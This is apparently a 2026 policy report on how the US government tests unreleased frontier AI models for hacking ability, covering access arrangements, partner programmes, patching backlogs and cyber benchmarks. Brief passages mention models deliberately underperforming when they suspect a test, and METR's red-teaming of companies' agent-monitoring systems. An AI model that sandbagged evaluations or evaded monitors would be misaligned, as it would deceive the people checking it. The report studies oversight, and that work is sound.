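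On 26 June, OpenAI announced that it would limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a small group of customers approved by the administration (The US News, *OpenAI restricts new AI model after Trump review*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*).

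Neither case looks much like Section 3. The order to Anthropic was compulsory and covered models already in use. OpenAI agreed to the limits on GPT-5.6, but the government seems to have made the final decision on each customer, whereas under Section 3 the developer and the government choose partners together. Any developer deciding that summer whether to join a voluntary review would have had both cases in mind.

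### The framework of August 2026

The agencies met their deadline. On 3 August, a White House official said the details of the tests were final but did not immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report the results, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems.

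The White House discussed the framework with developers at a staff-level meeting the next day. It had invited Anthropic and, reportedly, OpenAI and Google. All three had already reviewed a draft, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

Only the framework's benchmarks and thresholds are classified, Constantin reports. The rest is unclassified, but the White House has chosen not to release it. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy, who said that it covers the leading American models but exempts open-weight ones.

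Efforts to get the text have produced very little. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it, as Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages in September, but officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The administration later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

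### Who takes part

There is no public list of participants. OpenAI announced within days of the signing that it would comply (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). In early September, Altman called the review of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model productive, according to the Chinese financial news service 格隆汇 (Gelonghui, 2026, *OpenAI创始人奥特曼加大了对政府审查的重视程度*). By early October, the government had used the process for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to sources quoted in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026).

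The position of the other large developers is less clear. In late June the White House was still pressing Meta to submit its models, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026). At the end of September Meta, Nvidia and xAI joined the three leading companies in signing a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a plan built on independent audits and companies' internal controls. The commitment is separate from the Section 3 framework, so signing it does not show that a company lets the government test its models.

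In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part in the review (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Taken literally, that goes well beyond Section 3, which provides for access only to covered models. Wider access is still a sensible goal, because an ability threshold only works if someone also tests models that fall below it.

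It is also unclear who runs the reviews. Curi reports that the Commerce Department manages them, although the order gives it only a consulting role. In December VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down. Both reports could be true if Commerce deals with the companies and the NSA does the most sensitive testing.

VandeHei also reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. If he is right, the government is running a kind of review that Section 3 gives nobody the power to run. But he names no models and doesn't explain what "rejected" means. Some may be the June cases, and in others a developer may have agreed to wait. This one report isn't enough to conclude that the government now has a general veto, though it does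 make it harder to believe that a developer can safely ignore an unfavourable result.

### Three criticisms from the Congressional Research Service

The Congressional Research Service published its analysis on 9 July, before the framework was complete. It warned that the voluntary structure could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

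The order's text supports the worry that developers could refuse to take part. Section 3(b) describes what developers "would be able to" do, and the order sets no penalty for doing none of it. Joining also has a drawback, according to the Congressional Research Service, because participants may face more probing questions about a model's architecture and training data. But refusing may be harder in practice. A&O Shearman expects participation to be close to compulsory because a company that stays out risks harm to its reputation and more scrutiny from national security officials. The June interventions make that more plausible, and the three companies whose models matter most have all taken part. Still, informal pressure would have much less effect on a developer that didn't care about good relations with Washington.

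The worry about narrow criteria is harder to judge because the threshold is classified. The subject matter is certainly narrow, since Section 3 concerns only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered. Under the order, the NSA director can set the hacking threshold low enough to cover dozens of models or high enough to cover one. Section 3 does not exempt open-weight models. If the leaks are accurate, that exemption came from the people who wrote the framework, and they could remove it without a new order.

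The order provides for up to 30 days of government access before a developer's partners receive a model, but it sets no minimum, so the provision is weaker than the criticism implies. The Congressional Research Service describes a 30-day window, yet a developer that gave the government a model on Friday and its partners the same model on Monday would still have done what the clause describes. The order has no procedure for extending the period if testers find something alarming on the last day, and it doesn't provide for further access while the partners are using the model.

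Testers may have more than 30 days in practice. A developer can approach the government while a model is still in training, months before the 30 days begin. The order's 30-day limit also doesn't apply to the voluntary agreements that five companies already had with CAISI.

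## How can government testers work on an unreleased model?

Access to an unreleased model can range from a login to a complete copy of the model on a classified government computer. In general, the more a developer hands over, the more the testers can learn and the more the developer can lose. The form of access also affects what the developer and the testers can keep secret from each other. This matters most to the NSA, whose best tests may involve attack methods it doesn't want any company to see.

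### Working on the developer's servers

The simplest arrangement is an account on the developer's API, the interface through which other programs send text to a model and receive its output. The testers connect their own tools, run their hacking tasks and count the successes, while the model's weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can set this up quickly and close the account at any time.

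The developer's main risk is a leak. A tester could reveal the release date or the model's abilities, or a thief could steal the login. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys (a code that identifies an account) and had later probed its public-facing systems. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive. A key to an unreleased model would have been much more valuable to them. If a key is stolen, though, the developer can cancel it, which isn't possible with stolen weights.

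Secrecy is a bigger problem for the government, because every prompt passes through the company's computers. If an NSA tester asks the model to use a flaw that only the NSA knows about, the company may learn of it. The company can promise not to read or keep the prompts, but the testers have no easy way to check. So API access is best for exercises that would do no harm if the company saw them.

Developers can offer a version with reduced safeguards through the same interface. Filters around the model are easy to switch off, but if the developer trained the model itself to refuse, it may have to supply a separately trained version, which could differ from the product in other ways. Testers also need the product version so they can test its safeguards. Reducing the safeguards leaves the secrecy problem unchanged and makes a stolen login more dangerous, since the thief would get a hacking assistant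 that rarely refuses.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and developers often hide some or all of it from customers. This reasoning is most useful to testers when a model fails. A model that gives up on a break-in after forty steps scores zero whatever the cause, but its reasoning and command log may show whether it never found the flaw, found it but mistyped a command, or guessed that this was a test and stopped trying. An attacker with better tools could fix the mistyped command, so testers should treat that failure very differently from a failure to find the flaw. The written reasoning isn't a complete record of how a model reaches its decisions, though, so a transcript with no sign of deliberate underperformance doesn't rule it out.

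Developers worry that a rival could use leaked reasoning to train its own models, but they have shared it with outsiders. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how METR tested the companies' most capable internal models and learned how the companies used them. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies chose which non-public evidence could appear in the public report, but had no editorial control over that report. A government team could reasonably ask for the same terms, since four competitors accepted them from a nonprofit.

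Testers may also want permission to train the model further. Training on worked examples of break-ins might bring out skills that prompting misses, and extra training can make a model refuse less often. Testers should know the effects of such training on any model whose weights might leak, because a thief could do the same. The developer can run the training on its own servers and keep the weights there. But it then has to host a version that may be better at hacking than the original, and it sees the training examples, so the NSA could hardly use examples from its own operations.

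The results of further training are also open to argument. If a model breaks into a network only after training on 500 similar break-ins, the testers may have uncovered an ability or taught a new one. The distinction matters a lot to a developer deciding whether to open its API, since the developer can stop customers from training the model that way, but it matters little if someone steals the weights.

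### A copy on classified machines

If the testers had a copy of the weights on classified machines, they could use secret exploits and replicas of real military networks without anyone at the company seeing the prompts or results. They could also train the model as they liked, examine its internal computations and keep the exact version they had tested. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of the AI platform Hugging Face, says reproducing a test may require access to the weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

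Putting the model on the government's own system is by far the riskiest arrangement for the developer. A thief who broke into that system could copy the whole model. The developer would also have to trust that the government was using the model only for tests.

Installing a copy of the model on government computers could also be slow. A frontier model runs on many specialised chips, with software that the developer has tuned for it, and the government would need both. A badly installed copy might perform worse than the original, leading testers to underestimate the model.

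Instead of giving the government a copy for classified testing, the developer could run the model itself on servers approved for secret work, with cleared staff, and keep control of the weights. Around the start of May 2026, the Pentagon said that seven AI companies had agreed to deploy their technology on its classified networks, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon, was not one of them. So the engineering seems manageable, but the model that most needs a classified test may come from a developer on bad terms with the Pentagon.

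### What the CAISI agreements provide

The CAISI agreements of May 2026 support testing in classified environments, but NIST's announcement doesn't specify whether the company or the government would run the model there. It also doesn't mention copies of the weights, further training, written reasoning or a minimum period of access. It does state that developers "frequently" provide versions with reduced safeguards, which suggests that they sometimes don't.

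Under CAISI's agreements with developers, evaluators from across the government may take part in the tests, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that includes the NSA. A company that signs with CAISI may therefore be letting intelligence staff work on its model. NIST also describes the agreements as flexible enough to keep up with rapid advances in AI, which may mean that the two sides can agree on deeper access later without starting again.

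Under Microsoft's agreement, the company and government scientists will test its systems "in ways that probe unexpected behaviors" and build shared datasets and procedures for the tests, Insurance Journal reports. Sharing a dataset should save setup time and make results easier to compare. It also lets the developer see the questions in advance, so the government should keep some tasks private.

Publication of test results has become less certain. The American institute published its findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024. People familiar with the matter later told The Wall Street Journal that some officials thought the June 2026 executive order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays that account, reports that CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally but might no longer be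 able to publish the findings.

### Testers inside the company

A tester who works inside the company can learn things that prompting the model would not reveal, such as which attacks the company's own team has tried and which results worried its staff. To review one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2025) used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR staff have also spent three weeks at a time attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, which outsiders with only an API key could not have done. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

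Anthropic went further in October 2026, when it gave six METR employees access like that of its own staff. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) presents the arrangement as a way to be accountable without publishing commercially sensitive information or material that would help malicious actors. The six have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. That comparison is somewhat generous, because a bank can't decide which parts of an examiner's findings are confidential.

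Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories defined in advance. These include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to the Ukrainian report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). EconoTimes reports that Anthropic decides what falls within a category. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what Anthropic removed.

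This right matters more for some subjects than others. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed another of Anthropic's risk reports and counted five redactions. It thought revealing the removed passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risks, though it had a reservation about part of one redaction.

For a November report, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely publish its main conclusions, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence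 METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

For that report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much wider right than the one it described in October. The work began in August, before the announcement, which may explain the difference. Readers got METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but they couldn't check much of the reasoning. A report on hacking ability could easily have the same problem, since its most informative evidence might be a working exploit.

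Delaying the report on a pre-release test could do as much harm as redacting it. A report published three weeks after a model's launch can't help a bank decide whether to prepare for that launch. An agreement with government testers should therefore settle in advance whether the company may hold a report back, and for how long.

METR is a private organisation, and much of its work concerns AI agents that act against their developers' wishes rather than attacks by human hackers. Government testers could copy its arrangement with Anthropic, with some changes. They couldn't bring classified tests onto a company laptop. A company might also be more guarded with an official whose colleagues buy its products or decide on its export controls. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

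### A 30-day test, day by day

Alder plans to give Juniper, the invented model from earlier, to banks and power companies on 1 October. If the government gets access on 1 September, it has the full 30 days the order allows. The schedule below illustrates how testers might use those days. It doesn't describe the actual practice of CAISI or the NSA.

| Dates in September | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | Setup: connect the tools, check that the model runs properly, and repeat a few of Alder's own tests to see if the scores agree |
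| 5–10 | Automated tests: run a large set of hacking tasks several times each on the reduced-safeguard version |
| 11–18 | Expert attempts: specialists study the failures, improve the tools and work with the model on harder targets |
| 19–22 | Safeguard tests: try to get past the protections on the version meant for customers |
| 23–26 | Report: write up the findings, and let Alder correct errors and point out trade secrets |
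| 27–30 | Retest: repeat the most important tasks on the final checkpoint and amend the report |

A checkpoint is a version of a model saved at one point in its training. The last step is there because Alder may still be training Juniper in September, so the version it releases may not be the one the government tested first.

The automated tests depend more on computing power than on staff. Suppose the testers want ten attempts at each of five simulated networks, and each attempt takes ten hours, for a total of 500 hours. If Alder's access agreement lets them run ten attempts at once, they finish in just over two days. If it allows only two at once, they need more than ten days, and the expert attempts start more than a week late.

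Expert attempts are harder to speed up. A specialist has to read the transcripts, work out why the model failed, change something and try again. This work is also the most likely to reveal that a model can do more than it did in the first tests. Poor tools can hide a model's ability, as they may have done with o1 in 2024, and testers would probably not discover this within the first week of September.

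Now suppose the government gets Juniper on 20 September instead and Alder keeps to its release date. The testers have 11 days. Setup still takes four, which leaves seven days for work that should have taken 26. They could run the automated tests and spend the last day writing a short report, but they would have to drop the expert attempts, the safeguard tests and the retest. The report would contain a score, but nobody would know how much higher it might have been with better tools.

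Changing the model midway through testing can also make earlier results out of date. Suppose Alder replaces Juniper with a newer checkpoint on 15 September, after more training in programming. The automated results would then describe a model that Alder doesn't intend to release. The testers could run those tests again, but that would take six days and use up most of the time for expert attempts. Or they could carry on with the new version and write a report that combines automated results from the old version with expert attempts on the new one.

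A short retest at the end can reliably detect only large changes. If the old checkpoint solved 20 of 40 tasks and the new one solves 24, chance could explain the difference. A jump from 20 to 36 would be a clear warning, but the testers would have at most four days left to investigate it.

Testers who use an API may also not know if the company replaces the model or adjusts a filter. An access agreement should therefore require the developer to keep the tested version available and announce every change. Testers with a copy of the weights could be sure that their own version stayed the same, but they would still need to check that it was the one Alder released.

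The government could relieve much of this pressure by starting earlier. It could do the setup and first automated tests on a checkpoint from July or August, and save September for expert work on a nearly final model. Developers with a CAISI agreement can already arrange this. Alder would have to let outsiders see an unfinished product for longer, which increases the risk of a leak, but Alder would also learn of problems while it still had time to fix them.

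### Which government goes first?

In 2024, the American and British institutes both tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release. In September 2026, the White House tried to give the American institute priority.

On 9 September, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute. Some people in Britain feared that the US government would become the only reviewer of frontier AI.

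On 24 September, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) identifies Politico's sources as a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

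The American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners got the models. The official also said that the US went first "because they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The policy can't be long-standing, given the joint tests of 2024.

Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give its Mythos 5.1 model to the British institute, whose director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for testing. Anthropic announced that only a set of American organisations had access, and that it was working with the US government to include more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. Anthropic and OpenAI declined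 to comment on the request, and the White House did not reply to Politico or Bloomberg.

The official's reason makes more sense for foreign banks than for a testing institute, which would use the model to find dangers rather than to run a business. But the NSA's British counterparts got access to Mythos Preview through the AI Security Institute, so sharing a model with the institute may also mean sharing it with a foreign intelligence service. An American official could reasonably want to know what the model can do to American networks before sharing it, even with a close ally.

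That caution causes delay. If the British had to wait for the Americans to finish with Juniper on 30 September, their own 30-day test would end on 30 October. By then the banks and power companies would have had the model for a month, and Alder would have two days before the public release to act on anything the British found. If both teams tested at the same time, they would avoid this delay and could tell each other about problems with their tools. Alder would have to support two groups of testers at once, but developers have done that before, and Microsoft has signed agreements with both governments.

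On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its request within three weeks and that American developers could again give the British institute early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), carrying Reuters' account, noted that neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies had immediately responded. If the Telegraph is right, the American objection is gone for now. The British institute's access is still voluntary, so it can't insist on seeing the next model before release if a developer prefers to wait for Washington.

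## Who else gets a model early, and who decides?

Between the government's tests and a model's public release, a developer can give the model to a few selected organisations, which Executive Order 14409 calls trusted partners. Banks, power companies and makers of widely used software are the obvious candidates. The partners use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers have an equally good tool. This period is called the defenders' head start.

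### Glasswing and Daybreak

The two main partner programmes began as company projects. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to share Mythos Preview with about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorgan Chase. In the first weeks, Anthropic and these partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic estimates that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

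That standard favours large organisations, but it could still help small ones. A rural hospital doesn't serve 100 million people, but it runs software from companies that do. If one of those companies fixes a flaw, the hospital benefits if someone there installs the fix.

OpenAI's Daybreak offers vetted defenders GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work. According to OpenAI, the full version released in June 2026 scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. OpenAI calls the earlier preview "permissive-only", which suggests its main advantage was refusing fewer requests. Daybreak members therefore got a smaller lead over the public than Glasswing members did. But Daybreak also lets security vendors build the models into their own products, which could reach many more organisations than a partner list would.

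### From a flaw to an installed repair

A flaw has to go through five steps before anyone is safer:

1. **Discovery:** the model flags a possible vulnerability.
2. **Validation:** someone reproduces the problem and judges how serious it is.
3. **Disclosure:** the finder reports it privately to the people who maintain the software.
4. **Patch:** the maintainers write, test and release a repair.
5. **Installation:** everyone who runs the software updates it.

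A company that finds a flaw in its own code can skip the third step. A flaw in open-source software usually needs all five steps, and the maintainers are often volunteers. By convention, the finder keeps the details secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so users have time to update.

Anthropic also scans open-source software itself and publishes a running count of the results. These were the totals on 2 November 2026:

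| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Flagged by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without outside review, so some may be false alarms. Maintainers had patched only about 12% of the reported flaws, and fewer than 2% of everything the models had flagged. Anthropic says human review is the slowest step. By May, some maintainers had asked the company to send its reports more slowly.

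The low numbers had a better excuse in May. Maintainers had then patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, or 14%, and Anthropic pointed out that the 90-day period had only just begun. It has since ended for those early reports, but the patched share is no higher. (The November figure covers flaws of every severity, including some that a maintainer might reasonably leave for later.)

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Anthropic's dashboard listed 26,153 findings and 421 patches around the start of September. In the roughly two months before that, the models flagged nearly 12,000 more possible flaws, and maintainers patched about 200.

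Garrity, who works for a company that sells vulnerability data, also found only 202 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger. Among the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. The difference makes the backlog less worrying than its size suggests, but someone still has to read the reports to find out which flaws are serious.

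The security writer Bruce Schneier is more suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he objects that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Finders have good reason to withhold the details of an unpatched flaw. Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so outsiders can later check that it hasn't changed the details. But they can't yet judge how serious the unpatched flaws are.

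### What defenders can do in a month

Alder, the invented developer from earlier, plans to give its partners access to Juniper from 1 October until the public release on 1 November.

Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably leaves out unpatched flaws, so the real wait is longer. Suppose a partner bank uses Juniper to find a flaw in an open-source library on 3 October. It takes a week to confirm and report the flaw, and the maintainers release a patch on 24 October. The library's users then have eight days to install the patch before the public gets Juniper.

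The bank will probably manage that, but a water company that updates its systems once a quarter probably won't. Under the usual convention, the bank would keep the details secret until about 8 December, but from 1 November anyone with Juniper might find the same flaw. An attacker could also compare the library's old and new code to work out what the patch fixed.

A month is much more useful to a company that controls its own software and can send updates directly to users. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. It also patched a Firefox flaw found with GPT-5.5 two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest. Five of the six Firefox entries then withdrew, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). This shows how much a patch can matter just before an attack, though it isn't evidence for partner access, because GPT-5.5 was already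 public.

Finding vulnerabilities faster also makes more work for the people who install patches. Microsoft's July 2026 update fixed 570 vulnerabilities, 61 of them critical (Bicer, 2026, *Patch Tuesday July 2026*). *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, supports the 30-day government review but argues that trusted access must come with rapid prioritising of vulnerabilities and an effective way to fix them. It recommends money and technical help for small businesses, local utilities and open-source projects, for which a month is least likely to be enough.

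### How the head start can end early

A leak could end the head start at once. Each new partner adds people whose logins a thief could steal, and a list of confirmed but unpatched flaws would be nearly as useful to a thief as the model itself. Axios reports that the government's unpublished framework requires high-security storage and detailed access logs while officials review a model. It isn't publicly known whether partners must meet similar rules. Anthropic sets its own security requirements for Glasswing.

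Attackers may also get a similar model from somewhere else. In April, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, estimated that defenders had about six months before open-weight models caught up at finding bugs, as quoted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months.

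The first serious challenge came sooner, in August, when the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). So defenders may have had a lead of only about four months in finding flaws, but a somewhat longer one in exploiting them.

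According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai withheld the model's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it, then let anyone download them. Patching one serious flaw also takes two weeks at the pace Anthropic reported in May.

Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, as Baptista and Chen reported. It has a point, because a list of 200 organisations leaves out almost everyone. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need such tools. But a programme of that size would be hard to distinguish from a public release, and some of its members would probably be careless or dishonest. Each partner a developer adds helps protect more defenders but also makes a leak more likely.

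### CISA's late access and the Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The government itself was slow to join the defenders. CISA had no access to Mythos Preview in April and got full access around 10 June, about nine weeks after Glasswing began. Even then, the White House had not set clear rules for how CISA should use the model, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

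On 14 July the administration announced Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that the executive order had called for. Companies and agencies send in the software flaws they find, and staff check that each flaw is real. Engineers from government and industry then decide which to repair first and work on the repairs. The clearinghouse is also meant to stop several teams from scanning the same software. These tasks are sensible because human review is the slowest step.

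When Gold Eagle launched, its administrators were still building a system to share flaws without leaking them, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. A senior official warned that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" unless Congress renewed a 2015 cybersecurity information-sharing law due to expire in September.

Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but can't order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that, a month after the launch, experts called the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. That would be useful, but well short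 of the unmatched speed and scale officials promised.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

In June the administration also began to influence which customers got a model first. Two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's and the one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' source said the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate.

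OpenAI launched the limited preview on 26 June. Its announcement mentioned partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that OpenAI merely told officials who they were. But in a message to staff, Sam Altman described the government as approving customers one by one. He also said this was not OpenAI's preferred long-term arrangement. On 8 July the administration cleared OpenAI for a broad launch, according to Axios reporting quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

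The 12 days between those dates gave partners too little time to patch much of their systems. The preview makes more sense as extra time for officials to check the model and its safeguards.

### Who approves the partners?

On 17 July CNBC reported that the administration was deciding which organisations could use the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Glasswing and Daybreak partner lists would need explicit government approval, and Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of that approval. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* notes that CNBC's report relied on two people familiar with the matter.

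A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves AI releases, and said companies take part voluntarily. The report was about approving partners, not releases, so this doesn't fully answer it. Under the executive order, developers may "collaborate" with the government to choose partners, which could mean anything from informal discussion to a government veto.

Critics from different political camps dispute that the system is voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls it "voluntary" in name only. It argues that Commerce's June order against Anthropic's released models implicitly threatened every other developer. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the centre-right Foundation for American Innovation, reaches a similar conclusion and describes the result as preapproval.

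The critics are probably right about how the arrangement works in practice, at least for the leading developers. No known law requires OpenAI to submit a partner list, but OpenAI had just seen Anthropic take two models offline, and then delayed its own launch when officials asked. The evidence that every partner now needs approval is weaker, since it comes from two unnamed people. In September, though, Anthropic said it was working with the US government to add partners for Mythos 5.1, so officials evidently had some say in adding them.

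### Favouritism and foreign partners

Besides helping with defence, early access may give a partner a commercial advantage over competitors that have to wait, because a model that is good at finding flaws is usually good at ordinary programming too. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes trusted-partner status as possibly one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America.

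The Center for American Progress warns that an administration could secretly give a model to the Republican National Committee before an election and deny it to the Democratic National Committee. It presents this as a hypothetical, and there is no public evidence that anything like it has happened, but outsiders would have no way to find out if it did.

Company-run lists can be unfair too. CFR's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* notes that Glasswing left out OpenAI, Anthropic's fiercest rival. Glasswing did include Google, another rival, so competition can't be the whole explanation. But a company left off one developer's list can at least try another developer, and it would lose that option if the White House approved every list.

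The government has not published its partner list or its criteria. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that only a handful of companies were present when officials went through the framework in August. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, reported that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

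The government could reasonably keep the names secret, because attackers might target organisations known to have the model. The case for keeping the criteria secret seems much weaker. The government could say that partners must run important systems, protect the model well and be able to patch quickly, without naming any of them. Anthropic's estimate of 100 million people affected is crude, but outsiders can challenge it.

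Foreign organisations face the most uncertainty. By June, OpenAI had arrangements for its cyber models with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Find and Patch Vulnerabilities Faster*. But the GPT-5.6 preview later that month appears to have gone only to American companies. In August, it was unclear whether foreign governments could qualify as trusted partners under the new framework, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that allies outside the process would have to guess.

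American banks and hospitals run software whose maintainers live in other countries. If those maintainers have to wait for a model, their American users may have to wait longer for fixes. An American official might still reasonably worry that a foreign partner would leak the model or use it for spying.

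## How is a model's hacking ability tested, and what have tests found?

On 1 December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its hardest hacking test so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network without human help in every attempt that ran to the end. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model whose release the White House had limited in June, failed every time, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Henry de Zoete, who heads the institute, wrote that his team had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer", according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

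What such a result means depends on the kind of test. Testers use four main measures of hacking ability:

| Measure | What the model has to do | What the score means |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | Break into one small system and find a hidden string | Share of tasks solved |
| Exploit-development benchmark | Turn a known flaw into a working exploit | Share of exploits completed, or how far the model got |
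| Cyber range | Attack a whole simulated network | Share of attempts that reach the goal, or average steps completed |
| Time horizon | Solve tasks that would take human experts a known time | Length of human task the model completes at a stated success rate |

### Capture-the-flag tasks

In a capture-the-flag task, the tester hides a string of characters (the flag) in a system with a weakness. The model has to find the weakness and use it to read the flag. Marking is easy because the model either submits the right string or doesn't, so testers can set many tasks and run each several times.

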